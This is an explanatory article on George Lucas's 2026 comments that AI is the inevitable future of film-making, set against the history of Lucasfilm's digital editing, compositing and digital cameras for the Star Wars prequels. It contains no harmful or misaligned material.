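# George Lucas on AI and the precedent of digital cinema

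## What Lucas said about AI, and when

George Lucas, the American film-maker who created *Star Wars*, has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is the future of film-making and that nobody can stop it. His best-known remarks on the subject are in *The Last Picture Show*, an interview in the London film and art magazine *A Rabbit's Foot*. The entertainment press picked up the interview in July 2026. Lucas likened people who object to AI to people who thought the horse and buggy better than the car, and said that people could use AI itself to identify fakes. He had spent much of his career moving film-making from photographic film to computers, and the magazine presented his view of AI as an extension of that work.

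Lucas studied at the University of Southern California and directed *THX 1138* (1971) and *American Graffiti* (1973) before *Star Wars* (1977). No existing workshop could produce the visual effects he wanted for *Star Wars*, so he founded his own, Industrial Light & Magic (ILM). Later, frustrated with editing on film, he backed a digital alternative. Festival de Cannes' *George Lucas Honorary Palme d’or* also lists the sound company THX and the animation studio Pixar in its summary of his career. "I didn't want to run equipment companies," he told A Rabbit's Foot. "I just wanted the equipment." In 2012 he sold his production company, Lucasfilm, to Disney for $4 billion in cash and stock, according to Fortune (2024). PetaPixel's *George Lucas Says ‘There’s Nothing You Can Do About AI’* (2026) noted that he has not made a film in some years. His main project since then has been the Lucas Museum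 of Narrative Art in Los Angeles, which he founded with his wife, Mellody Hobson.

Digital cinema means shooting, editing, altering and projecting films as computer data instead of on photographic film. A film camera exposes a light-sensitive strip, usually at 24 frames per second. An editor cuts and joins a copy of the strip, and a projector shines a lamp through the finished print. A digital camera measures light with a sensor and stores each frame as numbers, a few for every point in the picture. People can then copy frames without loss, rearrange them without cutting film and change any part of them. In a 2024 talk, excerpted in the Festival de Cannes' *An encounter with George Lucas*, Lucas said he had used digital technology to finish what he had left unfinished in the first three *Star Wars* films.

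Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many existing works, called its training data, and produces new images, video, sound or text on request. For example, someone can type a description of a desert at dusk and get a few seconds of video of a desert that nobody filmed or modelled. The term "AI" also covers other software, such as tools that clean up a recording or trace the outline of an actor. People disagree about Lucas's remarks partly because nobody is sure which kind he meant.

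### The interview

Most of the piece is about the museum. Its writer, Andy Hazel according to The A.V. Club, wrote it as a profile and left out nearly all of the questions, so readers can't tell exactly what prompted Lucas's remarks.

AI comes up near the end, following an argument about film stock. Lucas describes friends at the Film Foundation, a group that preserves old films, who vow never to "do digital" because David Lean shot *Lawrence of Arabia* on film. He tells them that cinema is the moving image: "It's not a technology, it's an idea." Hazel then writes that the argument "extends to artificial intelligence", and Lucas takes up the subject with some energy. "Artificial intelligence means it's much easier for us to make movies," he says. He acts out a defender of the horse and buggy who complains that cars break down and need gas, and that people will soon turn them into tanks and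 kill each other. "There's nothing you can do about it," Lucas says, raising his hands. "That's progress, it's the future."

When Hazel pressed him on the risks, Lucas replied that if people want AI that "tells you when something is fake and where it came from", then "AI can do that". He added that humans can't, because "we're not that smart". Turning to AI's users, he said that people are responsible for what they say and do, and that "if you're doing something that's illegal you should be punished for that". He ended by saying that "whatever you do, you should be recognised", just as in real life.

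That is everything Lucas says about AI in the piece, and it comes to fewer than 150 words. Some of the framing is Hazel's. Hazel writes that Lucas sees digital tools as part of the "natural evolution" of an art form, where other film-makers see a rupture. Hazel also makes the link from digital cameras to AI, and writes that AI can "provide its own solutions". These may well be fair summaries of things Lucas said at greater length, but the piece does not quote him explaining why AI belongs with the earlier digital tools.

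### When he said it

The A.V. Club reported in July 2026 that the online feature had appeared earlier that month. SuperHeroHype's *‘It’s the Future’* (2026) covered the remarks on 14 July, PetaPixel and AsiaOne's *George Lucas believes AI is the 'future' of movie making* (2026) on the 15th, and Euronews' *George Lucas says AI is ‘the future’ of filmmaking* (2026) on the 16th. The print version came first. A bookshop listing, Golden Hare Books' *A RABBIT'S FOOT ISSUE 15 SCI FI*, dates the issue with the Lucas interview to May, ahead of that year's Cannes Film Festival. magCulture's *A Rabbit’s Foot #15* quotes the same phrase about the museum, his "most personal and grandest legacy", that introduces the web version. So Lucas made the remarks by spring 2026 at the latest.

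It is hard to tell how much earlier, because Hazel does not date the conversation and the clues conflict. Hazel describes "a mild morning in Cannes", "not long after" the director Francis Ford Coppola had handed Lucas an honorary Palme d'Or, the festival's career award. Festival de Cannes scheduled that presentation for 25 May 2024, so the description, taken literally, places the conversation in the last days of that month. But Hazel gives Lucas's age as 81, and he was at most 80 in May 2024, since AsiaOne gave his age as 82 in July 2026.

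Other details in Hazel's text date from later still. Hazel writes that the museum will open in less than a year, and the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art (2026) set its opening for 22 September 2026. Hazel also mentions that two senior curators had left "in recent months" and that Lucas had made himself lead curator. HENI's *George Lucas Will Curate His Own Museum* (2025) reported the second of two senior departures on 5 December 2025. In *Lucas Museum shocker*, the Los Angeles Times reporter Gelt quoted the interim chief executive's email telling staff that Lucas would continue to oversee the content. Hazel must therefore have finished the text between December 2025 and May 2026.

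The simplest explanation is that Hazel met Lucas at Cannes in 2024 and wrote the piece much later, updating his age and the museum news. A second conversation in between would also fit the evidence. A meeting at Cannes in May 2026, which Film Stories' *George Lucas on AI* assumed, fits poorly because the magazine was due out before that festival began.

The date matters because AI tools changed a great deal between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2026. If Lucas spoke in 2024, journalists were treating a two-year-old remark as a comment on the tools of 2026. The date also affects how the remark compares with another answer, which he gave to Brut, a French online video outlet, at the 2024 festival. Brut posted material from that interview on 24 May, the day before the award ceremony.

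Brut asked Lucas about AI in film-making, and Bold Entrance's *George Lucas Thinks Filmmakers Need to Embrace Artificial Intelligence* recounts his answer. He began with ILM's history, from miniatures, motion-control cameras (which can repeat a movement exactly) and stop motion on *Star Wars* to digital effects on *Jurassic Park*. "We've been using it for 25 years, and it's not AI," he said, explaining that ILM used "all the digital technology" because it had pioneered so much of it. He then called the change inevitable and compared doubters to people who did not believe cars would work and wanted to stick with horses.

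So Lucas was already comparing AI to cars replacing horses in May 2024. If he spoke to Hazel in the same week, the two answers show only that he was using the comparison that week, and they are poor evidence that he held the view for two years. The comparison also differs between the two answers. The doubters in the Brut answer think the car will fail, while those in the magazine think it will work but worry about what people will do with it, which is closer to what most critics of AI say.

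When Lucas says "It's not AI," he concedes that ILM's quarter-century of computer work was experience with something else. He still offers that work as a reason to expect AI to prevail, which makes sense only if AI resembles the older tools in whatever way made them prevail. He does not say in either interview what that resemblance is.

The museum's opening brought Lucas back into the news. AP's *George Lucas presents a galaxy of art that goes far, far past* (2026), a report from the September preview, covers the museum, which he called a "temple to the people's art", and the work on show there. The magazine interview and the Brut answer are the sources to use for his views on AI.

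### Five claims

Put together, the two answers contain five separate claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. AI continues the digital tools that film-makers already use.
2. AI makes films easier to make.
3. Nobody can stop it.
4. AI can identify what is fake and where it came from.
5. People stay responsible for what they do, and should face punishment if it is illegal.

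The claim of continuity has the least support in Lucas's own words, because Hazel makes the link in the magazine and Lucas made it to Brut with a reservation. The claim about ease is clearly his, but he does not explain it. "Easier for us" might mean easier for directors with a studio behind them or for anyone with a laptop, and it might refer to writing, shooting, effects or all three. He also does not discuss the fact that a step made easier for a director may be someone else's job.

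When Lucas says that nobody can do anything about AI, he is predicting that film-makers will use it whatever its critics think. He also calls this "progress", but the prediction doesn't establish that, since plenty of things have spread without making anyone better off. He does acknowledge that cars caused harm, and brings up the tanks and the deaths himself.

Lucas's claim about fakes covers two tasks, judging whether a picture is fake and tracing where it came from, and software might manage one but fail at the other. In both cases he describes a tool for finding things out. Hazel's sentence about AI providing its own solutions leans toward the summary "AI can self-regulate", but that goes further than anything Lucas said. Self-regulation ordinarily means that an industry makes and enforces its own rules, and Lucas mentions no rules that AI companies would write or penalties they would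 impose. When he turns to enforcement a moment later, he talks about human beings and illegal acts, which are for courts to punish.

This makes "there's nothing you can do about it" less fatalistic. Someone who wants offenders punished must think a society can influence how people use AI, even if it cannot prevent AI from arriving. How much it can do depends on what the law forbids. Lucas, who urged the US Congress in 1988 to protect films from alteration, does not say whether the law now forbids enough. "Recognised" is also unclear. He may mean that people should get credit for what they make, or that others should be able to find out who made it. The A.V. Club's writer found this part of the interview "a bit confusing", which seems fair.

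### How the press read him

Several headlines treated the remarks as advocacy. SuperHeroHype said Lucas "strongly" endorsed AI, GamesRadar+'s *There's nothing you can do about it* reduced his position to the futility of resistance, and Euronews joked that someone had "turned to the dark side". Film Stories' writer found the remarks depressing but argued that Lucas "isn't endorsing the technology so much as echoing" a common feeling that people will have to live with it. The article compared him with the actor Demi Moore, who had said at Cannes in May 2026 that fighting AI was a battle "that we will lose".

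That reading fits the raised hands and the horse and buggy, but it fits his opening sentence less well. If Lucas merely thought AI unavoidable, he had no need to say that it makes films much easier to make, or to call it progress. So he approves of it, but he gives little support for his view, naming no AI tool that he has used and no film that is better for one. He also never says "generative", although FlowingData took generative AI to be the subject. The A.V. Club pointed out that "AI" can mean anything from Respeecher, the voice software that the makers of *The Brutalist* used, to the regeneration of an entire blockbuster, and read his remarks as an extension of his feelings about digital film. FlowingData's writer wondered whether he would think differently if he were still making movies.

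Writers who admired Lucas were not surprised by his view, but some disputed that AI is like his earlier tools. Gizmodo's *George Lucas Is Pro AI, Which Shouldn’t Be a Surprise* argues that people operated the computers at ILM, whereas AI takes that work out of human hands. Digital Camera World's *I grew up idolizing George Lucas, but his passive stance on AI* agrees that AI makes film-making easier but objects that generative systems scrape existing works regardless of copyright. It also argues that generative AI strips out emotion, which Lucas repeatedly says is what films sell. Lucas would presumably deny that AI does this, because he says elsewhere in the interview that a film needs "someone that knows how to make movies" and has a story to tell. On that view, the emotion comes from the person, whatever the equipment. Gizmodo's objection is harder for him to answer, because it casts doubt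 on whether such a person is still making the film once software generates the shots.

The same columnist called Lucas passive and asked for a middle ground, in which AI exists and people do something about it. His remarks on punishment already fit that description, though only barely. Film Stories disputed that AI was inevitable. It argued that generated footage still looked not quite real and cost so much to produce that OpenAI had scrapped Sora, its video generator, and it quoted the director Christopher Nolan's view that the public has "thoroughly rejected" AI. It concluded that generative AI's dominance "won't be quite so inevitable" if audiences stay away from films visibly made with it.

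## How Lucasfilm moved editing and visual effects to computers

Few people in the film business thought digital film-making was inevitable when Lucas began paying for it in 1979. ILM already used electronics to control its cameras, but computers could not yet produce cinema-quality pictures at a price anyone would pay. Over the next fourteen years, editing and visual effects started moving to computers, much as Lucas wanted. He was better at predicting this change than at picking the machine that would bring it about. His own editing machine sold badly, and he gave up his graphics team nine years before its first feature film.

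### Cutting and combining pictures on film

In the 1970s, film editors still joined shots with tape or glue. Assistants kept the leftover film in bins and searched through it whenever an editor wanted a few frames back. Lucas, who had started out as an editor, called this a "19th century process", according to Lucasfilm's *The EditDroid*. He knew that small changes mattered. In Academy of Achievement's *George Lucas*, he describes re-cutting early scenes of *Star Wars* himself on Sundays because they weren't working, and fixing them by moving the cuts by about a foot of film. A foot of 35-millimetre film is 16 frames, or two-thirds of a second. To try such a change, an editor had to undo a join, find the missing frames, splice them in and resynchronise the soundtrack.

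Visual effects were more laborious still. To put a model spaceship into a sky, ILM had to combine two separately filmed pictures, a job known as compositing. It used an optical printer, a camera that re-photographs other strips of film onto a fresh negative. Simply exposing one picture on top of the other would leave the ship transparent, so the crew needed mattes, which are strips of film that block light from part of the frame. Mark Vargo, in *Blue Screen Process*, explains the method he learned at ILM on *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980). It went roughly like this:

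1. The crew filmed the ship against a blue screen, then printed the negative onto black-and-white film with blue light. The screen came out clear on this print.
2. They made two more black-and-white copies, one recording the red in the shot and one the green. The green copy also stood in for blue, because a blue copy left coloured fringes.
3. They sandwiched the negative with the blue-light print to make two sorts of matte. Cover mattes blocked the area around the ship, and a hold-out matte blocked the part of the background where the ship would go.
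4. They copied the background onto its own strip.
5. They exposed the new negative four times, rewinding it after each pass: the red copy with red light, the green copy with green light, the green copy again with blue light, and finally the background with the hold-out matte in place.

All this produced a shot with two elements. Vargo says that some shots had up to 62 more.

Each generation of copying also reduced the image quality. Grain built up, contrast changed, and a badly fitted matte left a glowing line around the subject. Richard Edlund, who photographed the effects for *Star Wars*, says in Invention & Technology's *Star Wizards* that audiences had learned to expect something to happen when the screen went fuzzy. To offset the loss, ILM filmed its effects in VistaVision, a 1950s format with a negative twice the normal size that captured more detail.

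For *The Empire Strikes Back*, ILM filtered the air in its optical department to keep dust off the film. The department had to composite 415 shots in less than a year, according to the trade magazine *American Cinematographer*. It used an Apple II home computer to work out the frame counts for lining up the strips of film, and a small processor controlled the new optical printer. The magazine reported that Lucas rejected some of the early composites because they looked too sharp. So the photographic method was still improving when he began to replace it, and computers were already helping to run it.

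### The Computer Division

In 1979 Lucas hired Ed Catmull, a computer scientist at the New York Institute of Technology, to start a computer group at Lucasfilm, which grew into the company's Computer Division. Lucas told the journalist Ron Magid in the mid-1990s that he had wanted it to produce a nonlinear editing system, a laser printer and a more efficient way to render, or draw, computer images. Nonlinear editing lets an editor reach and move any shot immediately, without cutting film or copying tape in order. "We were basically trying to digitize the entire process," Lucas said. In an interview in Communications of the ACM, Catmull adds digital sound and, later, games to the list.

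When Magid asked Lucas whether he had foreseen a time when film-makers could create almost anything after the shoot, Lucas said no. "You take one step at a time," he explained. He mostly knew that the existing way of finishing a film was slow and that electronics would make it easier.

The graphics team had a more definite ambition of its own. Alvy Ray Smith says in *Pixar History Revisited* that the group he led had wanted to make the first completely digital film, and had wanted this since about 1975, four years before it came to Lucasfilm. He describes Lucas as the second of three wealthy patrons whose support kept the idea going. The artists at ILM did not share this ambition. Catmull recalled that they thought his group's work irrelevant because they saw a computer image as something on a cathode-ray tube. "It was television," he said in an interview quoted in Norwood's *Catmull Interview*.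 Their view had some basis, since a television picture of the time held far less detail than a frame of film.

### EditDroid

Ralph Guggenheim oversaw the work on editing. His team wanted to scan film into a computer, but the hard disks of the early 1980s were too small and too expensive to hold hours of footage. So the team put the pictures on videodiscs, which were about the size of a vinyl LP, and had a computer control the players. The pictures were analogue video, and only the record of the editor's decisions was digital. *Lucas Film Innovations Spawn Varied Ventures*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times article, is therefore not quite right to call this the first digital editing system and to say that it moved films onto computer disks.

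Lucasfilm and a manufacturer, Convergence Corporation, launched the machine as EditDroid at a broadcasters' convention in 1984. Robley (1993), in *Digital Offline Video Editing*, describes how a production used a later version. Technicians copied the developed film to videotape. At the start of each take, the picture showed the film's edge numbers, which identify individual frames of the negative. An outside company then transferred the tape to discs that held 30 minutes and cost $90 each. Productions ordered two sets so the machine could dissolve between two shots on the same disc or use one shot twice. An editing room with six to ten disc players rented for $2,000 a week.

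The editor worked at a console with a Sun computer, a large screen for watching the cut, and a touchpad with a knob for winding back and forth. The computer display showed the shots as small pictures and their order on a timeline. When the editor chose a take, the computer looked up its position and a player jumped to it. The editor marked the shot's first and last frames, and the computer added them to a list. To play the scene, the computer went down the list and started one player as another finished. The editor saw a continuous sequence without anyone having to physically join the shots, and could move a cut by 16 frames by changing a number.

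With too few disc players, EditDroid could not play a whole sequence directly, and the editor had to record parts of it to tape to watch them. The picture quality of the discs was also much too poor for a cinema, so a laboratory still had to cut the original negative, following a list of frames that the computer produced once the editing was finished.

Some people liked EditDroid. Lucasfilm's staff told Robley that the director Steven Soderbergh had used it on *Kafka* and again on *King of the Hill*. Lucas used it in the early 1990s for his television series about the young Indiana Jones. But it sold poorly. Shamir, in *The Lost City of NLEs*, a newsletter from an editing-software company, says that only 30 machines were made, and other counts are as low as 24. Lucasfilm attributes the failure to high prices, wary editors and the difficulty of storing large amounts of good footage. Shamir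 also blames breakdowns, and quotes the colourist Marc Wielage, whose company refused to pay for its EditDroid until it worked. Lucasfilm eventually told the company to keep the machine, which went to the dump. It also did not help that Lucasfilm demonstrated EditDroid with scenes from *Return of the Jedi*, a film that Lucas had not edited on it.

The discs were probably the most serious problem. Shamir's newsletter reproduces a memoir by an unnamed former manager, who says that getting footage onto disc took a week or two. In 1988 the manager saw a demonstration by Avid Technology, a new company whose editing system stored pictures on computer hard disks, and concluded that EditDroid was finished. The manager proposed a partnership with Avid, but Lucasfilm's leadership refused. The manager then closed EditDroid down twice, only to find the staff back at work a week later, and heard that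 this was because Lucas could not accept the product's failure. This explanation is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but Lucasfilm did keep the business going until 1993.

Avid's prospects were also uncertain at the time. It sold its first few systems in 1989, mostly to editors of commercials in New York, and the systems' picture quality was fairly low, according to Broadcast Beat. But hard disks kept getting larger and cheaper, while nobody developed a cheap way to record videodiscs. Lucasfilm sold its editing technology to Avid in 1993. Lucasfilm's *Edgar Burcksen, Pioneering Digital Editor, Passes Away* says that Avid incorporated EditDroid into Media Composer, which is still one of the main editing systems in film and television. It is hard to establish how much of the original design survived. Shamir suggests that Avid adopted ideas such as the timeline and the winding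 knob, and may not have reused much else.

By the end of the 1990s, leading directors were cutting expensive films on Avid's and similar systems. Lucas had been right that editors would stop handling film, but most of them never used the machine he had backed. Editors also lost a way of getting to know their footage. Walter Murch, who cut *Apocalypse Now*, has written that winding through reels in search of one shot made an editor familiar with all the others.

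### Compositing by arithmetic

While the editing team struggled with discs, the graphics team represented the optical printer's mattes as numbers. A computer picture is a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. In *Compositing Digital Images*, Porter and Duff (1984) proposed adding a fourth value, the alpha channel, which gives the share of the pixel that a layer covers. An alpha of 0 means the layer is absent there, 1 means it covers the whole pixel, and fractions describe soft edges and see-through things such as haze.

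They also proposed storing colours premultiplied, which means already multiplied by alpha. For example, if a pure red object covers half a pixel, the computer stores (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) instead of (1, 0, 0, 0.5). Placing layer A over layer B then takes one short formula:

C = A + (1 − a)B

A and B are the premultiplied colours of the two layers, a is the alpha of layer A, and C is the resulting colour. The computer applies the formula separately to red, green and blue, then uses it again to calculate the alpha of the result.

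Suppose the edge of a spaceship covers 60% of a pixel and has a brightness of 0.8. Its premultiplied value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The opaque sky behind it has a brightness of 0.5 and fills the other 40% of the pixel, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The finished pixel has a brightness of 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68.

Multiplying the ship by a replaces the cover matte, and multiplying the sky by 1 − a replaces the hold-out matte. Because both multipliers come from the same number, they can't slip out of line as two strips of film could. If the director wants a darker ship, an artist can change 0.8 to 0.7 and the pixel becomes 0.62, with the sky untouched. The artist can repeat this from the stored layers a hundred times without adding grain.

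If a third layer D is added at the back, and b is the alpha of layer B, the formula gives A + (1 − a)B + (1 − a)(1 − b)D, whether the computer combines A with B first or B with D first. An artist can therefore merge several foreground layers, save the merged image and try it over different backgrounds.

Porter and Duff demonstrated compositing with *Road to Point Reyes*, a landscape by their colleague Rob Cook. Its foreground is grass over a rock, over a fence, over a shadow, over more grass. Behind that are a hillside with a wet road, and then a rainbow, mountains and sky. They compared the approach to writing a large program in separate modules, so that a small mistake in one object does not force the computer to redo the entire image. In compositing, at least, the digital tool continued the older one, because it kept the division of labour that optical printing had required. The production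 knew who had filmed, painted or programmed each layer, and that person could change it without affecting the others.

The method assumes that the shapes inside a pixel overlap more or less at random, which fails when two layers share an edge. Porter and Duff had to work out one such case, a planet with fire in front of it and behind it, piece by piece. They credited Catmull and Smith, among others, with the alpha channel, and did not claim to have invented mattes. Bruce Wallace and Marc Levoy had derived a longer formula at the cartoon studio Hanna-Barbera in 1980, according to notes on their work in *Merging and Transformation of Raster Images for Cartoon Animation*. Premultiplying simplified the formula, and that version spread. *Interpreting Alpha* (2015) roughly estimated that the entertainment industry alone had used alpha blending more than 10²¹ times.

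### Letting go of Pixar

None of this paid for itself. Bob Doris, who helped run the Computer Division in the mid-1980s, told the Los Angeles Times that "we were 10 years ahead of the commercial reality". The graphics team was also no closer to making its digital film. Smith had negotiated with a Japanese company to make one about Monkey, the hero of the Chinese classic *Journey to the West*, but he backed out after calculating that the computing would still cost too much.

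Lucasfilm decided to spin the team off. It approached 20 prospective buyers without success, according to AppleInsider's *GM and Philips nearly bought Pixar*, which draws on a book by Catmull. It then nearly reached a deal with General Motors and Philips. General Motors wanted the team's modelling software for designing cars, and Philips wanted its computer for displaying medical scans. When the deal failed, Steve Jobs, who had recently left Apple, funded the spin-off.

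According to Smith's *Pixar Myth No. 1*, Jobs invested $10 million in a new company, Pixar, in return for 70% of it, and the employees held the rest. Smith therefore rejects the common claim that Jobs bought Pixar from Lucas for $10 million. Pixar paid half of the investment to Lucasfilm for rights to the technology and used the other half to operate. Lucasfilm could go on using the technology, which mattered a good deal for ILM.

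When Lucas sold Pixar in 1986, nobody was bidding for an animation studio. The New York Times' *Steven Jobs's Stake in Pixar* (1986) reported that the company would make powerful computers and software for graphics and image processing, and did not mention films among its plans. That business failed, and Pixar eventually sold its image computer to another company for $2 million, according to Ohio State University's history of computer graphics. Pixar ran out of money several times, and by about 1991 Jobs had put in $50 million. Its first feature, *Toy Story*, came out in 1995. Pixar's films went on to take $3 billion, and the Los Angeles Times called the sale "arguably one of the worst deals in movie history". Festival de Cannes was right to count Pixar among the things Lucas started, though he was no longer funding it when it succeeded.

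### From a glass knight to dinosaurs

The graphics team had already put a character into a live-action film before it left. In *Young Sherlock Holmes* (1985), a knight made of stained glass leaps out of a church window and advances on a priest. The knight appears in only a few shots, but they showed that a computer-made figure could share a scene with an actor and look solid. The team used a laser to record the images onto film, one of the jobs Lucas had set up the division to do.

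ILM was slow to follow this up. When Scott Ross (2011) joined ILM from a video company in the late 1980s, he could not understand why the effects crew still worked optically. Video artists already had digital machines that let them paint on a frame or alter a running clip. But film demanded much more detail than video, and ILM's optical department was among the best in the world, so the company had less reason than most to change.

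Three films changed its mind. For *The Abyss* (1989), ILM made a column of seawater that glides through an underwater base and imitates the faces of the people it meets. No model maker could have built it, because it had to bend, ripple and reflect the room around it. *Terminator 2* (1991) went further by giving a computer-generated figure a leading role. An actor plays the villain, a killer made of liquid metal, in most scenes, and ILM used computers to create the shots where he melts or changes shape. The effect therefore had to match the actor across many scenes.

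Computers were good at smooth, shiny surfaces such as water and chrome, but living animals were harder. Steven Spielberg had planned to use miniature puppets for the walking and running dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* (1993), until ILM's animators showed him computer-made tests. The finished digital dinosaurs had skin, weight and muscles, and appeared in daylight beside human actors. They are on screen for only a few minutes, and full-size mechanical creatures appear in much of the other dinosaur footage. Lucas named the film to Brut as his example of digital effects. It convinced many film-makers that a computer could make almost anything, which hurt people who built models.

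Better software had helped, and much of it came from the team that Lucas had let go. At Lucasfilm, Catmull, Cook and Loren Carpenter had aimed to draw a picture from 80 million tiny surfaces, when the best systems of the day managed about 40,000. Their program, Reyes, led to Pixar's RenderMan. The Los Angeles Times says effects artists used RenderMan or software inspired by it for the villain of *Terminator 2*.

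Catmull also describes a link from this work to AI. Researchers in computer graphics published their methods, chip makers used them to build better graphics processors for games, and those processors became powerful enough to run neural networks, the technique behind today's generative AI. The link is real, and Lucas could have mentioned it, but it is a link through hardware, and programs that use the same hardware don't necessarily do similar work.

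Competitors soon challenged ILM's lead. Before *Jurassic Park* opened, director James Cameron, model builder Stan Winston and former ILM head Ross had set up a rival company, Digital Domain. Los Angeles Times' *The Force Is Still With Him* reported that people with powerful workstations were also ready to undercut the big companies. Lucas now had most of what he had asked the Computer Division for. His editors worked on screens and his effects artists could create creatures on computers, but the cameras on set still used film.

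## How the Star Wars prequels replaced film in the camera

By the mid-1990s, film cameras fit poorly with the way Lucas worked. Before ILM could alter a shot on a computer, a laboratory had to develop the negative and a technician had to scan it frame by frame, and afterwards ILM had to record the result back onto film. This was manageable for the few minutes of digital dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, but Lucas was planning three *Star Wars* prequels in which nearly every shot would go through a computer. He shot *The Phantom Menace* (1999) almost entirely on film. For *Attack of the Clones* (2002) and *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), he used digital cameras that Sony had developed partly because he asked for them.

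### Why Lucas wanted a digital camera

Lucas had come to like inexpensive effects while working in television. On his Young Indiana Jones series, where he worked in video, he aimed for a couple of hundred effects shots an episode on a budget below $50,000. He told American Cinematographer that film held about seven times as much detail as video, which made digital effects on a feature roughly ten times as expensive. According to Magid, the comedy *Radioland Murders* (1994) was then a final test of what Lucas's team called the digital backlot, in which computers supply much of the scenery.

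He also wanted to see his footage immediately. Using film is "like working with the lights out", he told Magid, because nobody can look at the work until the next day. With a digital camera, the crew could check focus and exposure on a monitor before taking the set-up apart. Fred Meyers, ILM's high-definition engineer, told American Cinematographer that they could also call up the original footage of a scene while lighting a new element for it, to match the two more accurately. That was probably the camera's biggest advantage for a film like this, since footage of an actor on a blue stage might have to match a desert shot on another continent.

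The other argument for digital was speed. In an interview reproduced in *Rick McCallum Pushes for a Digital Revolution* (Thomas, 2001), Lucas's producer, Rick McCallum, said the crew changed tapes twice a day. With film they would have reloaded 18 to 20 times, losing three to five minutes each time, which adds up to an hour or more. Footage could be in the editing system an hour after the crew shot it, whereas film from Tunisia would have gone to London for processing and taken three or four days to come back as tape.

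Digital cameras also suited how Lucas liked to direct. He told American Cinematographer that he wanted to let the real world "invade" his creation and fix the shots afterwards, instead of fighting the weather to match a storyboard exactly. Recording shots as data let him start changing them sooner.

### Getting Sony to build one

*How Star Wars Originally Went Digital (Archives)* (Fice, 2010) contains an account by Larry Thorpe, who ran Sony's professional camera business in the United States. In late 1995 McCallum bought a Sony digital video camera for behind-the-scenes footage. Lucas transferred some test shots to film and decided that only their resolution was too low for cinema. At a dinner in 1996, Lucasfilm asked Sony for a high-definition camera that recorded 24 frames per second, like film. Television cameras ran at other speeds, which made transfers to film difficult.

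Sony hesitated because it was not sure enough people would buy such a camera. Thorpe told the writer William Kallay in 2000 that a few people at the company had wanted to make one for over ten years, but people at the factory thought film-makers loved film too much. Lucas helped persuade Sony by promising, as Thorpe remembered it, "You build it, I'll use it." In return, Lucasfilm accepted the compression that Sony had already chosen for HDCAM, its upcoming high-definition tape format.

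Before *The Phantom Menace*, Lucas told *American Cinematographer* that "change is inevitable" and that film would go out of use. He says much the same about AI today. But when he made the prediction about film, he was also persuading a doubtful manufacturer to help it come true. Digital cameras would presumably have reached cinema without him, though perhaps later, and his certainty at the time is not good evidence either way.

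The new camera was not ready for *The Phantom Menace*, so Lucas tried digital shooting on only a few shots, filmed later during pick-ups. A post in *Star Wars* (2004), a thread on a video-makers' forum, identifies these shots as the night scene in which the Jedi master Qui-Gon tests the young Anakin's blood. In March 2000 Lucas watched tests from the finished prototype on film and approved the camera. Filming of *Attack of the Clones* began that June, according to Mix.

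### What the tape kept

The camera was the Sony HDW-F900. A prism inside it split the light between three sensors, for red, green and blue, each with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The sensors were nominally 2/3-inch, but their picture area was just under 10 millimetres wide, less than half the width of a 35-millimetre film frame. A smaller sensor keeps more of the scene in focus. Meyers put the depth of field at 2 to 2.5 times that of 35-millimetre film. This was not always welcome, because directors often blur a background to draw attention to a face. His crew sometimes focused slightly in front of the actors to get the blur back.

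The sensors produced more data than the tape could hold. To reduce it, the camera first converted red, green and blue into one brightness signal and two colour signals. Eyes are less sensitive to fine changes in colour than in brightness, so it kept only half as many samples of each colour signal along every line. Engineers call this 4:2:2 sampling. On average, each pixel then has one brightness value and one colour value. At 10 bits each, that makes 20 bits per pixel:

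1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 frames × 20 bits = 995,328,000 bits per second

Ten bits each for full red, green and blue would have taken about 1,493 million, so a third of the data had gone before the recorder started work. The recorder then made further cuts:

| Stage | Brightness samples per line | Samples per line, each colour signal | Bits per sample | Million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
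| Camera signal | 1,920 | 960 | 10 | 995 |
| After resampling for tape | 1,440 | 480 | 8 | 498 |
| After compression | 1,440 | 480 | 8 | about 113 |

The tape therefore lost a quarter of the horizontal detail in brightness and half of what remained in colour. Going from 10 bits to 8 cut the number of possible shades from 1,024 to 256. The compression ratio of 4.4 to 1 comes from Sony's description of a successor that used the same tape. That description also gives a total recorded rate of 185 million bits per second for television, at which a tape lasted 40 minutes. At 24 frames per second a tape lasted 50 minutes, which implies a rate of about 148 million bits per second. The difference between 148 million and 113 million is sound and error-correction data.

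(The count of 480 colour samples follows from the 3:1:1 sampling described in another forum thread, *HDCAM and the F900* (2007). Meyers has given the figure as 960, which fits the signal before it reached the tape.)

The tape kept about one in nine of the camera's 995 million bits. The loss was less visible than that ratio suggests, because compression mostly removes detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. Lucas also cropped the picture to a widescreen shape, 2.40 times as wide as it was high, which left about 800 of the 1,080 lines. The spare lines let him move the frame up or down during editing.

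Lucas told the New York Times in 2000 that the results were "technically indistinguishable from film". Thorpe, who was selling the camera, made a more modest claim to Kallay: it equalled a 35-millimetre print, which had lost detail through repeated copying, but the original negative held far more detail. Comparing the camera with a print is fair for audiences, who never see the negative, but less so for effects artists, because ILM scanned negatives.

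### Better cameras for *Revenge of the Sith*

John Knoll, an effects supervisor at ILM, explained in Studio Daily's *Star Wars' John Knoll on Using the Force of Next-Gen High-Def* (2005) how the missing colour made blue-screen work harder. Software finds the outline of an actor in front of a blue screen by looking for where the blue stops. If the colour changes more gradually than the brightness, the outline is vague, and fine hair can end up with a line around it. Knoll said his team got good results on *Attack of the Clones*, "but it was more work than with a film scan". The camera also handled overexposure badly, so a brightly coloured object could break into bands instead of fading smoothly to white.

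For *Revenge of the Sith*, Lucas moved to Sony's HDC-F950 and a new tape format. The format stored red, green and blue for every pixel (4:4:4 sampling) at 10 bits each, and recorded 440 million bits per second, about three times the earlier rate. The data was still compressed, but ILM could cut out blue screens more easily, brighten shots further and enlarge them when Lucas wanted a closer view. Sony also claimed that the camera had about one stop more exposure latitude than its earlier studio camera, enough to handle highlights up to twice as bright. The sensors were the same size as before. Knoll said that almost every part of the high-definition experience had "improved considerably" in three years.

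### Films that got there first

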